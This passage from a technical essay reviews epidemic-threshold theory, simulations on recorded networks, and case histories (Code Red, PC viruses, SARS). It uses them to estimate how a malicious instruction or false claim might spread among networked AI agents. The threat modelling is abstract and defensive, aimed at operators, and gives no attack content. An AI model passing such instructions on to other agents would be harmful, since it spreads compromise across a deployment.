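where $R_{\text{static}}$ is the reproduction number if every link were certain to carry the contagion, and $F(d)$ is the chance that a link is used within a time $d$ of the infection. With the timetables above, $R$ reaches 1 at these infection durations:

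| $R_{\text{static}}$ | Messages at random times | Messages in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 minutes | 4.1 hours |
| 10 | 6.3 minutes | 6 minutes |

Bursts raise the required duration about sixfold in the sparse network but make almost no difference in the dense one, where the contagion can spread if only one link in ten is used in time. Henderson and colleagues likewise found that burstiness matters little in networks that are dense or have very uneven degrees.

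The effect reverses if the bursts occur in an agent's whole activity instead of on separate links. Suppose the same timetable covers all of an agent's conversations, each with a new partner, and the agent catches the claim in one of them. It is then probably in the middle of a burst and has on average 4.5 more conversations in the next two hours, compared with two if conversations were evenly spaced. This fits the conclusion of *Small inter-event times govern epidemic spreading on networks* (Masuda and Holme, 2019) that short gaps between contacts control spread, not long ones.

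This distinction may explain some of the conflicting results listed in *Spreading dynamics on networks* (2014). Bursts slowed spread in studies of email worms and of rumours on a phone network, but sped it up in a study of sexual contacts. An operator who knows only that agents' messages are bursty can't tell whether the usual threshold is too high or too low.

### When an average over time is good enough

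Valdano, Re Fiorentin and colleagues (2017), in *Epidemic Threshold in Continuous-Time Evolving Networks*, worked out when a static map of a changing network gives the right threshold. The map must weight each link by the share of time it is active. If $\langle A\rangle$ is the resulting matrix, the threshold is $\beta/\mu = 1/\rho(\langle A\rangle)$, provided that either the order of contacts makes no difference or recovery is slow compared with changes in the network. Perra and colleagues' model meets the first condition, and the formula reproduces their threshold. In simulations of a bursty network, the formula worked only when recovery was slow.

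School contacts recorded every 20 seconds give some idea of what "slow" means. In *Infection propagator approach to compute epidemic thresholds on temporal networks*, Valdano, Poletto and Colizza (2015) merged these records into longer and longer windows. For infections lasting about 33 minutes on average, the calculated threshold stayed accurate up to windows of about three minutes, as long as each merged link kept the total duration of its contacts. For infections lasting 40 seconds, the threshold lost accuracy at much shorter windows. In most of their comparisons, merging made the threshold too low, which overstates the risk.

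*Temporal interactions facilitate endemicity in the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic model* (Speidel, Klemm and colleagues, 2016) concluded the opposite, that a static average usually understates the risk. Suppose agents spend a tenth of their time in group chats of eleven, with new members each time, and otherwise talk to nobody. Each agent has one contact on average, so the averaged network has a threshold of $\beta/\mu = 1$. If each chat lasts as long as an average infection, the paper's approximation puts the threshold at 0.29. An infected agent in a chat can start a chain of infections there before the chat ends, which outweighs the effect of other infected agents having no contacts at the time. The true threshold is probably higher than 0.29, because the approximation ignores that a chat of eleven soon runs out of susceptible members.

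The disagreement arises partly because Speidel and colleagues let infection and recovery happen at any moment, whereas calculations in fixed steps, like the one for the three agents, allow each node only one change per step. They found that fixed steps can reverse the direction of the error. They also found an exception to their own result, which is that slower changes raise the threshold when contacts consist of isolated pairs, because the contagion often dies out within a pair before either member meets anyone new.

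Moraes and Ferreira (2026) report another apparent exception in *Intermittent quarantine suppresses epidemic spreading beyond simple contact reduction*. When links switched on and off at random, a static network with half the links predicted the threshold well. When each node was instead active half the time, the SIS threshold was up to 60 per cent higher than on a static network with half the nodes removed, and about 3.2 times that of the full network. Moraes and Ferreira argue that fewer contacts alone do not explain this increase, because an inactive node can recover without infecting anyone.

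However, a link in their simulations works only when both of its ends are active, which is a quarter of the time. A time average would therefore predict a threshold four times that of the full network. The measured threshold is lower than this prediction, which agrees with Speidel and colleagues.

Inactive periods had a clearer effect on hubs. With them, the contagion on a star-shaped network with a very large hub died out much sooner than on a static star with half the transmission rate. In large static SIS networks, isolated hubs can sustain an arbitrarily weak contagion. Moraes and Ferreira conjecture that they may be unable to do so when nodes have inactive periods.

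### Healthy nodes that avoid infected ones

In an adaptive network, the contagion changes the links. Some agent systems already adjust which agents talk to each other. Niu and colleagues mention AgentPrune, which removes redundant or harmful messages, and G-Designer, which learns a communication network for each task.

In 2006, Gross, Dommar D'Lima and Blasius, in *Epidemic dynamics on an adaptive network*, added a simple form of avoidance to the SIS model. A healthy node cuts each link to an infected neighbour at a rate $w$ and links to a randomly chosen healthy node instead. The first infected node therefore loses its links at rate $w$ while it recovers at rate $\mu$, which gives

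$$R = \frac{\langle k\rangle\beta}{\mu + w}.$$

*Fast-variable reduction to complex contagion unifies epidemic models* (2026) shows that the contagion can invade if $\beta$ exceeds $(\mu+w)/\langle k\rangle$. Gross and colleagues' formula assumes that every infection lasts the average time and gives a somewhat lower threshold, but the two formulas agree when rewiring is very slow or very fast.

Suppose agents have 20 neighbours on average, infections last an hour, and a healthy agent takes 12 minutes on average to cut a link to an infected one. Rewiring raises the invasion threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 transmissions per link per hour. But solving Gross and colleagues' equations shows that an established outbreak can persist down to 0.23. Between 0.23 and 0.30, extinction and a lasting outbreak are both stable. At 0.25, $R$ is 0.83, so a single infected agent cannot start a large outbreak, but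 an already large outbreak keeps about 70 per cent of the agents infected.

Avoidance works best while infections are rare, because the few infected agents soon lose their links. In a large outbreak, many links join two infected agents, which agents don't cut. When one recovers, it is still linked to an infected neighbour. Rewiring also gives healthy agents more links to each other, so a contagion that reaches them spreads quickly.

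As with strong group exposure, lowering transmission back to 0.25 would therefore not end an outbreak that has already taken hold. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. The gap between the two thresholds can be much wider. In one of Gross and colleagues' simulated networks, an outbreak persisted at a transmission probability of 0.008, about half the invasion threshold from their formula.

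*Simulation algorithms for Markovian and non-Markovian epidemics* (2023) reproduced the hysteresis in networks of 10,000 nodes by starting some runs with 1 per cent of nodes infected and others from an established epidemic. *Fluctuating epidemics on adaptive networks* (Shaw and Schwartz, 2008) also found two stable outcomes when recovered nodes were temporarily immune. *Adaptive networks* (2010) reports that Gross and colleagues' equations lose accuracy as the mean degree falls, so the exact thresholds are less certain for agents with few contacts.

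### Replacing infected nodes

*Prudent behaviour accelerates disease transmission* (Scarpino, Allard and Hébert-Dufresne, 2015) studies how replacing sick people with healthy ones can backfire. For example, when a teacher catches flu, the school brings in a healthy substitute, who takes over the teacher's contacts. In a well-mixed model, however, this has the same effect as faster recovery, so it always makes the epidemic smaller.

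On a network, replacement helps at first because most of the substitute's new contacts are healthy. Later, many of the pupils are infected too, so replacement exposes a healthy person to infection. Gross and colleagues' rewiring never gives a healthy node a new infected contact, since it only replaces links between healthy and infected nodes with links between healthy ones.

If $w$ now stands for the replacement rate, the invasion threshold is the same as for rewiring. With 20 neighbours on average, infections of one hour and $w = 5$ per hour, the two models compare as follows:

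| Response | Invasion threshold (per link per hour) | Lowest rate at which an outbreak persists | Infected share in an established outbreak at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 79% |
| Healthy nodes rewire | 0.30 | 0.23 | 70% |
| Infected nodes replaced | 0.30 | 0.17 | 95% |

The two responses do equally well on the invasion threshold, but once an outbreak is established at 0.25, replacement leaves more nodes infected than doing nothing.

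Scarpino and colleagues also point out that the effects of a small, temporary drop in the replacement rate can be hard to undo. At a transmission rate of 0.15, two replacements per hour are enough to keep the contagion out, but ending an established outbreak takes 2.9 per hour. At 0.25, four per hour keep it out, but no rate ends an established outbreak. This last result depends on the model taking substitutes from the same population, so that when few healthy nodes remain, each takes over many contacts.

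The model also predicts that an epidemic speeds up shortly before its peak. Scarpino and colleagues fitted exponential growth to the first eight weeks of seventeen American flu seasons, and in every season later cases rose above the fitted curve. Mosquito-borne dengue in Puerto Rico rarely showed this pattern. The comparison is consistent with replacement, but they acknowledge that seasonal changes combined with different infection rates in adults and children could also explain the flu data. Replacement does not worsen an epidemic if it happens before the infected person has passed on the disease.

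### Caution without changing links

Nodes can also become more careful without dropping contacts. In *Adaptive behaviors neutralize bistable explosive transitions in higher-order contagion*, Mancastroppa, Karsai and Barrat (2026) modelled people who take more precautions as more of their neighbours, or more of their groups, become infected. For a simple contagion, these precautions greatly reduced the infected share but left the threshold unchanged, because almost nobody is taking them when the contagion first arrives.

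That result relies on the mean-field approximation. In the model, a node with one infected neighbour multiplies its transmission parameter by $e^{-1/\langle k\rangle}$, which lowers the chance of infection by only 5 per cent if the average node has 20 neighbours, but by 22 per cent if it has four. Caution should therefore raise the threshold somewhat in a sparse network.

For contagions that spread through group exposure, caution had the opposite effect to rewiring and narrowed the range of conditions with two stable outcomes. When people responded to infected groups, the range disappeared because several infected people were rarely in the same group at once. *Higher-order network adaptivity* (2025) finds that changing group memberships can also remove the two stable outcomes that pairwise rewiring creates. An operator therefore can't assume that every way of avoiding infection will produce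 the hysteresis in Gross and colleagues' model.

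## Simulations on measured networks: how large the errors are

To isolate the error that comes from a network's structure, researchers simulate a contagion on a recorded network, such as friendships on Facebook, at rates they choose, and compare the result with a formula's prediction. Because they wrote the transmission rule themselves, any gap beyond chance comes from the formula's approximations. When the contagion is well above its threshold, simple theory does better in these tests than readers might expect from the last three sections. The errors are larger at the threshold, where the well-mixed formula is often wrong by a factor of several.

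### The best case for simple theory

Gleeson, Melnik and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy of Mean-Field Theory for Dynamics on Real-World Networks*, simulated three processes on 21 recorded networks. For the SIS model, they compared the simulations with the degree-based equations, in a version that also includes which degrees tend to link to each other. On each network they chose the transmission rate at which the theory predicts that half of the nodes end up infected, and calculated the error as

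$$E = \frac{I_{\text{theory}} - I_{\text{simulated}}}{I_{\text{theory}}},$$

where $I$ is the infected share. The median error was 3 per cent, so where the theory predicted 50 per cent infected, a typical simulation gave about 48.5 per cent. The error exceeded 10 per cent on only three networks: users of the encryption program PGP (16 per cent), an electronic circuit (23) and the power grid of the western United States (29). In all 21 cases the theory predicted too many infections.

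This accuracy depends more on how many links a node's neighbours have than on the mean degree. On a map of the Internet's main component networks, the error was only 3 per cent, even though the mean degree is 4 and 96 per cent of the nodes have ten links or fewer. A node's neighbours on that map have 474 links on average.

Mean-field theory ignores that infected nodes tend to have infected neighbours, partly because one infected the other. Suppose agents A and B are neighbours. If B has 500 links, A hardly affects whether B is infected, so treating their states as independent causes little error. If B has three links, A is one of only three agents that could infect it, and the independence assumption fails. On the power grid, the average node's neighbours have about four links each.

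Gleeson and colleagues checked this explanation on random networks with almost no clustering or communities. With the mean degree fixed at 5, the error rose from 7 to 16 per cent as the mean degree of neighbours fell from 11 to 5.

The theory did worse on the voter model, in which nodes copy the state of a randomly chosen neighbour until all of them agree, much as agents might settle on a convention. Gleeson and colleagues compared the predicted and simulated probabilities that disagreement survives for a given time. The median error, measured on the logarithm of that probability, was 21 per cent. Having well-connected neighbours did not reduce the error much, and it was 44 per cent for the Internet map. They attribute the theory's worse performance to the fact that the time to agreement depends on chance events within a single run, whereas the infected share in an SIS model is similar from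 run to run.

### Why clustering often does little harm

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Tree-Based Theory for Networks with Clustering*, Melnik, Hackett and colleagues (2010) took theory that assumes a network has no short loops and applied it to clustered networks, which do have them. They compared the predicted size of the largest connected cluster with simulations of bond percolation. The match was very good on the Internet map and all 100 university Facebook networks, but poor on the PGP network and the power grid.

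Clustering can't be the main reason for the failures, because the power grid has the lowest clustering of these examples (0.08, compared with 0.23 for the Facebook network of the University of Oklahoma). Across a larger set of recorded and artificial networks, clustering accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation in error, while a measure based on distance accounted for 94 per cent. This measure is the average number of steps between two nodes, minus the average in a randomly rewired network with the same degrees and degree correlations, all divided by the mean degree. Melnik and colleagues suggest trusting the theory if the result is below about 0.1. It is 0.45 for the PGP network and 3.9 for the power grid.

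Their explanation uses a simple model of how a contagion fans out. If each step away from a node reaches $\lambda$ times as many new nodes as the step before, two nodes in a network of $N$ are about

$$\frac{\ln N}{\ln \lambda}$$

steps apart, and the percolation threshold is $1/\lambda$. When distances are longer than the theory expects, $\lambda$ must be smaller than it assumes, and the true threshold is higher. Facebook networks contain many triangles, but they also have enough links between distant groups to keep distances short. The derivation covers only networks with negligible clustering, so it supports the distance rule without fully explaining why it works on clustered ones.

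These two studies are the strongest evidence for simple theory. They suggest that if agents have many links, or mostly link to hubs, the degree-based equations will give a good estimate of how many agents an established simple contagion infects. The estimate is likely to be worse for small teams. In the earlier example of teams of five with one outside link per agent, each agent's neighbours have only five links. With 1,000 agents, the average distance between two agents is about seven steps, compared with fewer than five if all the links were random. An operator should therefore expect sizeable errors by either rule.

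Gleeson and colleagues measured errors only far from the threshold and left the accuracy of the thresholds themselves to later work. Melnik and colleagues also tested the theory on Watts's model of complex contagion, in which a node adopts once a large enough share of its neighbours have adopted. The theory worked on the Facebook and Internet networks when the required share varied between nodes, but it failed even on Facebook networks when every node needed the same share. Agents that all run the same language model may be closer to this second case.

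### Errors at the SIS threshold

A simulated SIS contagion on a finite network always dies out eventually, so researchers need a rule for locating the threshold. In *Epidemic thresholds of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model on networks*, Ferreira, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2012) restarted the contagion from an earlier active state whenever it died out. They took the threshold to be the transmission rate at which the number of infected nodes fluctuated most relative to its average. This method gave the correct threshold on networks that rewire constantly, for which the degree-based formula is exact.

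They then used it on several kinds of artificial network. When every node had ten random links, the degree-based and spectral formulas both gave 0.100, while the simulated threshold was about 0.111 (1/9). For a single hub and its neighbours, the simulated threshold was about 1.5 times the spectral value. On power-law networks without degree correlations, both formulas were accurate at $\gamma = 2.25$. At $\gamma = 2.75$, the spectral threshold fell at the right rate as networks grew but was off by about 30 per cent. At $\gamma = 3.5$, a single threshold did not describe the largest networks well, because the fluctuations had two peaks, one at the threshold for the biggest hub to sustain the contagion and another at the threshold for the densest part of the network to do so.

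*Spectral properties and the accuracy of mean-field approaches for epidemics* (Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) extended the tests to networks with degree correlations and to 99 recorded networks. The spectral threshold was below the simulated one on every recorded network, with a median error of 16 per cent and a range of 2 to 66 per cent. A more complex version, which tracks the joint states of linked pairs, reduced the median error to 11 per cent. Errors in this direction are expected because the spectral equations can only overstate spread. At worst, such errors make an operator too cautious.

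The degree-based threshold, by contrast, does not always err on the safe side. Silva and colleagues found that on artificial networks with $\gamma = 2.3$, it was too high when hubs mostly linked to poorly connected nodes and too low when hubs linked to each other. With larger $\gamma$, it was much too high.

Silva and colleagues list the mean degree of every network, so the well-mixed threshold, $1/\langle k\rangle$, can be compared with their simulations, although they did not test it themselves. It is too high on 85 of the 99 networks. The median ratio of the well-mixed value to the simulated threshold is 3.7, and on about a quarter of the networks the ratio is more than ten. An operator who relied on the well-mixed threshold would often conclude that a contagion will die out when it can persist.

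Six of the networks that appear in both studies show how the errors compare:

| Network | Mean degree of neighbours | Error in infected share, far above the threshold | Spectral threshold | Well-mixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent words in English | 666 | 1% | 10% too low | 8.3 times the simulated value |
| Political blogs | 100 | 1% | 12% too low | 2.4 times |
| US airports | 60 | 6% | 17% too low | 3.3 times |
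| PGP users | 13 | 16% | 22% too low | 7.3 times |
| Electronic circuit | 4.0 | 23% | 48% too low | 18% too low |
| Power grid | 4.0 | 29% | 66% too low | 5% too low |

The third column comes from the degree-based equations, so its difference from the fourth is only partly due to distance from the threshold. Still, a 1 per cent error in the infected share does not imply a 1 per cent error in the threshold.

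The well-mixed formula does best on the power grid, where the other theories do worst. The well-mixed formula does not account for large hubs, but the grid has none. The spectral radius mostly reflects one small part of the grid, equivalent to about 24 of its 4,941 nodes, so a contagion just above the spectral threshold may stay localised there. Silva and colleagues found that the spectral formula was generally less accurate the more the network's leading eigenvector was concentrated on a few nodes. An operator with a full map of the links can calculate this concentration to get some warning of a large error.

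Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks*, derived separate SIS thresholds for communities within a network. They report that their theory agreed with simulations on one artificial network and one recorded contact network. Separate thresholds could be useful for agents that work in teams, but a single recorded network is a narrow test of the theory.

### Percolation thresholds

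For SIR outbreaks, the most detailed formulas come from message passing, a method that calculates each node's chances from those of its neighbours. Karrer, Newman and Zdeborová (2014), in *Percolation on sparse networks*, start from the probability $H_{i\leftarrow j}$ that the link from node $i$ to its neighbour $j$ does not lead to the giant component. If the contagion crosses each link with probability $T$, then

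$$H_{i\leftarrow j} = 1 - T + T\prod_{k} H_{j\leftarrow k},$$

where $k$ runs over $j$'s other neighbours. Either the contagion fails to cross the link, or it crosses and none of $j$'s other links leads to the giant component. A computer starts with guesses for all these probabilities and recalculates them until they stop changing. The resulting cluster sizes closely matched simulations on a map of the Internet and on a file-sharing network of 62,586 nodes.

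The same equations give a threshold of one over the largest eigenvalue of the non-backtracking matrix, which describes routes that never go straight back along the link they just used. This gives the correct value of 1/3 in the earlier example of agents with four randomly arranged links. Karrer and colleagues proved that on a network with loops, the non-backtracking threshold is never higher than the true one. The equations overstate the spread on these networks because they count a node twice when two routes lead to it.

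*Predicting percolation thresholds in networks* (Radicchi, 2014) compared three formulas with simulations on 109 recorded networks. The non-backtracking threshold was never too high, as has been proved, and it was the best of the three overall. But Newman's degree-based SIR formula came closer on about 40 per cent of the networks, even though it needs only a list of degrees. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, for example, the simulated threshold was 0.0955. The degree-based formula gave 0.0943, the non-backtracking matrix 0.0871 and the spectral radius 0.0759. The well-mixed value is 0.21. The degree-based formula can be too high or too low, so an operator can't use it as a safe limit.

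Radicchi also found that the non-backtracking threshold became less accurate as the true threshold rose. It did badly on roads, power grids, offline social networks and biological networks. *Assessing Percolation Threshold Based on High-Order Non-Backtracking Matrices* (2016) reports the same weakness in a refined version of the formula, tested on 42 networks. It also found that all its predictions were more accurate on networks with a higher mean degree, whereas Radicchi saw no strong effect of link density.

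A low estimate of the threshold is cautious when the operator wants to prevent contagion, but risky when the operator uses percolation to work out how many links can fail before agents lose contact with each other. A network with threshold $T_c$ can lose a share $1-T_c$ of its links. If the formula gives 0.2 and the true threshold is 0.4, the operator will expect the network to survive losing 80 per cent of its links when it can survive losing only 60 per cent.

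### Message passing on networks with many short loops

In *Message passing on networks with loops*, Cantwell and Newman (2019) found that estimates from the standard message-passing method differed substantially from simulations on a network of 13,861 physicists linked by joint papers and on the PGP network. The worst errors were in the average size of the small clusters. This size matters to an operator who relies on staying below the threshold, because it determines how many agents a contagion reaches before it dies out.

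The correction lets each node also receive messages from nodes with which it shares a short loop. Including triangles removed most of the error, and including loops of four nodes removed nearly all of the rest. The number of cases to average over grows exponentially with the number of links around a node, so the corrected method averages over a random sample of them. Eight samples per node were enough on these two networks. According to the review *Message passing methods on complex networks* (2022), the uncorrected method may never converge when a network has many short loops. Researchers are still working on corrections, for example in *Ensemble-level loopy message passing with generalized-edge closure for percolation* (2026).

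Cantwell and Newman note that direct simulations of percolation run about as fast as their message-passing method. An operator with a network map detailed enough for message passing could therefore simulate outbreaks on it instead, and would see how much they vary as well as their average size. Formulas are still useful for proving limits, such as the guarantee from the spectral threshold, and when only the degrees are known.

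### Predicting outbreak size from R

Even a correct reproduction number, $R$, may predict the size of an outbreak poorly. Holme and Masuda (2014), in *The basic reproduction number as a predictor for epidemic outbreaks*, simulated SIR contagions on 12 records of who contacted whom and when, including emails, forum replies, Facebook wall posts and face-to-face contacts. For 400 combinations of transmission probability and infection duration, they measured $R$ by counting how many others the first infected node infected on average, so their values contain no error from a formula.

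Contagions with the same $R$ produced outbreaks of different average sizes, and sometimes the contagion with the higher $R$ produced the smaller outbreak. Holme and Masuda describe one way this could happen. If half of the agents join a system a week after the other half, a contagion that spreads quickly but briefly may have a high $R$ and die out before the second half arrives, while one that spreads slowly but lasts for weeks may have a lower $R$ and reach both halves.

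$R$ tended to be a worse predictor where contacts were burstier. This finding is tentative, because Holme and Masuda correlated 31 features of the networks with six measures of the results, using only 12 data sets. About nine of the 186 correlations would look significant by chance. They also found that $R$ and outbreak size were often strongly correlated, and concluded that $R$ is probably good enough for most practical purposes. An operator could reasonably use it to compare two defences whose $R$ values differ a lot, but a small difference may not mean much.

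### The errors side by side

| Study | Networks | Theory and what it predicts | Typical error | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleeson and colleagues | 21 recorded networks | Degree-based; SIS infected share | Median 3%, at most 29% | Too many infected |
| Melnik and colleagues | Facebook, Internet map | Degree-based; percolation cluster size | Very small | Not reported |
| Melnik and colleagues | PGP users, power grid | Degree-based; percolation cluster size | 6.5 and 11 percentage points on average | Not reported |
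| Ferreira and colleagues | Artificial power-law networks, $\gamma = 2.75$ | Spectral; SIS threshold | About 30% | Too low |
| Silva and colleagues | 99 recorded networks | Spectral; SIS threshold | Median 16%, range 2–66% | Always too low |
| Silva and colleagues | 99 recorded networks | Spectral with pairs; SIS threshold | Median 11%, range 2–60% | Always too low |
| Calculated from data in Silva and colleagues | 99 recorded networks | Well-mixed; SIS threshold | Median 3.7 times the simulated value | Too high on 85 networks |
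| Radicchi | 109 recorded networks | Non-backtracking; percolation threshold | Grows with the true threshold | Always too low |
| Radicchi | 109 recorded networks | Degree-based; percolation threshold | Smaller than the non-backtracking error on about 40% of networks | Both ways |
| Karrer and colleagues | Internet map, file-sharing network | Message passing; cluster size | Very small | – |
| Cantwell and Newman | Joint papers, PGP users | Standard message passing; cluster size | Substantial; very small after correction for loops | Not reported |
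| Holme and Masuda | 12 records of timed contacts | Measured $R$; ranking of outbreak sizes | Often a strong correlation | Sometimes reversed |

### What a correct map and a known rule leave out

In each study, the theory and the simulation use the same network data and transmission rule, so the errors in the table are only part of the error in a forecast for a working system. If a malicious instruction passes between agents twice as easily as the operator measured, the true $R$ is twice the calculated one, which matters far more than a 16 per cent error in the spectral threshold.

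Mistakes in the network map can matter even more. In the earlier example of 100,000 agents with four links each and one coordinator with 600, the spectral radius is about 24.6. An operator whose map left out the coordinator, perhaps because it was a shared file and not an agent, would calculate a spectral radius of 4 and a threshold about six times too high. Simulations on the same incomplete map would not reveal the mistake.

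Silva et al. and Radicchi also simplified their networks by ignoring the direction and strength of links and keeping only the largest connected part. Holme and Masuda treated an email as a contact in both directions. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that can read from a feed but cannot write to it. None of the recorded networks connects AI agents, and some, such as the networks of adjacent words, do not carry contagion at all.

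Most of the simulations also assume that each exposure acts independently and at a constant rate. Agreement between theory and simulation can't show that agents behave this way. If agents adopt a false belief only after hearing it from two sources, a formula and a simulation that both assume simple contagion could agree closely and both be wrong.

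## The record from computer worms, epidemics and infrastructure

A real outbreak, unlike a simulation, tests the network map and the transmission rule together. When a formula predicts the outbreak wrongly, the cause could be errors in the map or the measured rates, people's reactions to the outbreak, or a wrong assumption about how it spreads.

### Code Red

The well-mixed model, which assumes random contact, had one of its best results on Code Red, a computer worm (a program that spreads between machines without help from their users). On 19 July 2001 the worm infected at least 350,000 web servers running Microsoft's IIS software. The assumption of random contact was accurate because each infected server ran 99 parallel processes that tried to infect randomly chosen Internet addresses.

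Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled the infected share $a$ of vulnerable servers as

$$\frac{da}{dt} = Ka(1-a),$$

which is the SIS equation without recovery. With $K = 1.8$ new infections per server per hour, the curve matched hourly counts of the worm's probes at one site reasonably well. At that rate the number of infected servers doubles every 23 minutes at first.

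The worm's code gives a rough check on $K$. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) reports that each process waited up to 21 seconds for an address to answer. If most addresses never answered, an infected server tried about 17,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses each hour. A $K$ of 1.8 then implies about 450,000 vulnerable servers, which is plausible given the number infected.

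An earlier version of the worm shows how much the random contacts mattered. It exploited the same flaw, but a programming error made every copy try the same sequences of addresses. Infections grew only linearly, and the worm never reached many machines.

The two papers disagree about how the outbreak ended. Staniford and colleagues concluded that the worm had found most of the vulnerable servers before it switched itself off at midnight, as its author had programmed it to do. But the number of probes fell during the last few hours, which cannot happen in a model without recovery. Zou and colleagues added two effects to the model. First, administrators were cleaning, patching and disconnecting servers, and more than 150,000 infected machines had stopped sending probes before midnight. Second, the worm's own traffic overloaded some routers, which slowed its spread. Zou and colleagues represented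 this slowdown by multiplying the infection rate by $(1-I/N)^3$, where $I$ is the number of infectious servers out of $N$. When 30 per cent of servers are infectious, the rate falls to about a third of its initial value.

Zou and colleagues' model matched the decline and estimated that about 60 per cent were infected by the evening, compared with close to 100 per cent in the simpler model. The 60 per cent depends on the model, because they chose its parameters to fit the data. Even so, two models that both fit the early growth gave very different final sizes. The simpler model was wrong because it ignored behaviour and assumed a constant transmission rate. Neither error changed the prediction that the worm could spread, because $R$ starts at 16 with the fitted values.

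The simple model's success did not extend to the next worm, Code Red II, which appeared on 4 August and aimed seven out of eight infection attempts at addresses numerically close to its own. Staniford and colleagues judged it significantly harder to model because its spread depended on where vulnerable machines clustered. A malicious instruction that agents pass mainly to their teammates would be hard to model for the same reason.

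### Computer viruses that stayed rare

Computer viruses need some help from users to spread, such as sharing a diskette or opening an attachment. From 1991, Jeffrey Kephart, Steve White and David Chess at IBM adapted epidemic models to these viruses. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) drew on six years of incident reports from several hundred thousand PCs. Fewer than 10 per cent of the thousands of known viruses had ever appeared in an incident. Those that did took months or years to become widespread, and even the most common infected only a small percentage of computers.

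This pattern is hard to reconcile with a well-mixed model. White (1998), in *Open Problems in Computer Virus Research*, explains that in such a model $1 - 1/R$ is both the chance that a single introduction takes off and the share of computers infected once the infection level stabilizes. If one computer in a thousand is infected, $R$ must be 1.001. Nearly every successful virus would need an $R$ that close to one, and White could think of no reason why that should be so.

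One possible explanation is that people exchange software mostly with a few partners. According to *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), local exchange explains why viruses spread more slowly than exponentially, and many viruses never appeared in incidents because they were below the threshold. White doubted that local exchange was enough, because a virus could persist indefinitely on a college campus, but that wouldn't explain why it stayed rare elsewhere.

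Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proposed that hubs remove the threshold and allow a virus to persist at very low prevalence. They analysed reports of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Strains that survived their first two months had characteristic lifetimes of about 14 months if they infected documents or the boot sectors of disks, and six to nine months if they infected program files, even though anti-virus software was usually available within weeks of the first report. However, they inferred the hubs from the structure of the Internet and did not measure the contacts along which the viruses spread. In White and colleagues' data, the ten most common viruses all infected boot sectors and spread on diskettes.

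Later measurements of email contacts only partly supported the hub explanation. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, reconstructed the address books of 16,881 users of a university system. A few people had very many contacts, but the distribution of contacts fell off much faster than a power law. People with long address books also tended to appear in many other people's (the correlation was 0.53), which helps a virus spread. If every recipient opened and forwarded it, a virus that took hold would reach about 54 per cent of users. The network could therefore carry a large outbreak, so something else, such as cautious users or anti-virus software, must have kept email viruses rare.

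A third possibility is that the viruses never reached the steady state the formula describes. The Brain virus spread when people started their PCs from diskettes, and it declined once most PCs had hard disks. White and colleagues concluded that changes in machines and operating systems affected worldwide prevalence more than anti-virus software did. White later objected that such changes don't explain why so few viruses ever spread widely. That could be because most viruses were below the threshold, so a combination of local contacts and changing parameters seems more likely to me than any single error.

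The same computers can also form different networks for different viruses. In *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues compared four networks that viruses and worms had used, and none had a power-law distribution of links. To prevent an epidemic by protecting the best-connected users first, administrators would have to protect about 10 per cent of all users if the virus spread through address books, but about 87 per cent if it spread to everyone a user had recently exchanged email with. A virus writer can switch from one network to the other by changing a few lines of code. Balthrop and colleagues therefore recommended limiting how many new connections a machine can make per second, which works on any network. Such a limit would have slowed the Nimda worm about 400-fold. The limit resembles the fixed budget per sender in Niu and colleagues'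 model of AI agents, where $R$ does not depend on the network either.

### SARS in cities with the same R

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) spread from China to several other countries in early 2003. Early estimates of $R$ ranged from 2.2 to 3.6. Meyers, Pourbohloul and colleagues calculated in *Network theory and SARS* that, at those values and with an average of 9.7 days between one infection and the next, China should have had between 30,000 and 10 million cases in the first 120 days. China reported 782 in the first three months, which suggests an $R$ of about 1.6.

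Part of the error arose because researchers had estimated $R$ largely from hospitals and crowded apartment buildings, where people have unusually many contacts, and then applied it to whole populations. An operator would make the same mistake by measuring how readily a false claim spreads within one busy team of agents and applying the result to a whole deployment.

The other part was the assumption that an $R$ above one guarantees an epidemic. Meyers and colleagues compared three networks with the same threshold: a simulated city based on Vancouver, a random network in which people have about 20 contacts each, and a network in which most people have very few contacts and a small minority have very many. At $R = 3$, their equations give these results for the last two:

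| | Random network | Network with a few very connected people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one initial case causes an epidemic | 94% | 12% |
| Share of people infected if it does | 94% | 12% |

In the uneven network, the first case usually has few contacts and infects nobody. A first case with one contact causes an epidemic about 6 per cent of the time, and one with 50 contacts about 95 per cent of the time. The risk rises quickly once the disease is spreading, because people who catch it from others tend to be well connected. With five such cases, the chance of an epidemic is about 90 per cent.

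Toronto and Vancouver both received infected travellers from the same Hong Kong hotel before the World Health Organization issued its first alert. Toronto had 247 SARS cases and Vancouver had five. Chance could explain the difference, but the two cities also responded differently. *Coordinated Response to SARS, Vancouver, Canada* (Skowronski, Petric and colleagues, 2006) reports that the first Vancouver patient had no household contacts except his wife, who was already infected, and that hospital staff took full respiratory precautions within 15 minutes of his arrival. In Toronto, the first patient infected her son at home. He then spent 18 hours in general observation in an emergency room, and staff isolated him only after 21 hours.

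The United States is a better test of the role of chance, since it had 67 imported cases and only two from local spread. If each imported case had a 12 per cent chance of starting an epidemic, the chance that none would is about 1 in 5,200. Luck and uneven contacts alone therefore can't explain why no epidemic started if $R$ was 3. $R$ must have been lower, either because of precautions or from the start.

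### Herd immunity and Manaus

The threshold also gives an estimate of when an epidemic should start to decline. If a share $h$ of a well-mixed population is immune, each case infects $R(1-h)$ others, which falls below one when $h$ exceeds

$$1 - \frac{1}{R}.$$

This is the classical herd immunity level. At $R = 2.5$, a common early estimate for COVID-19, it is 60 per cent.

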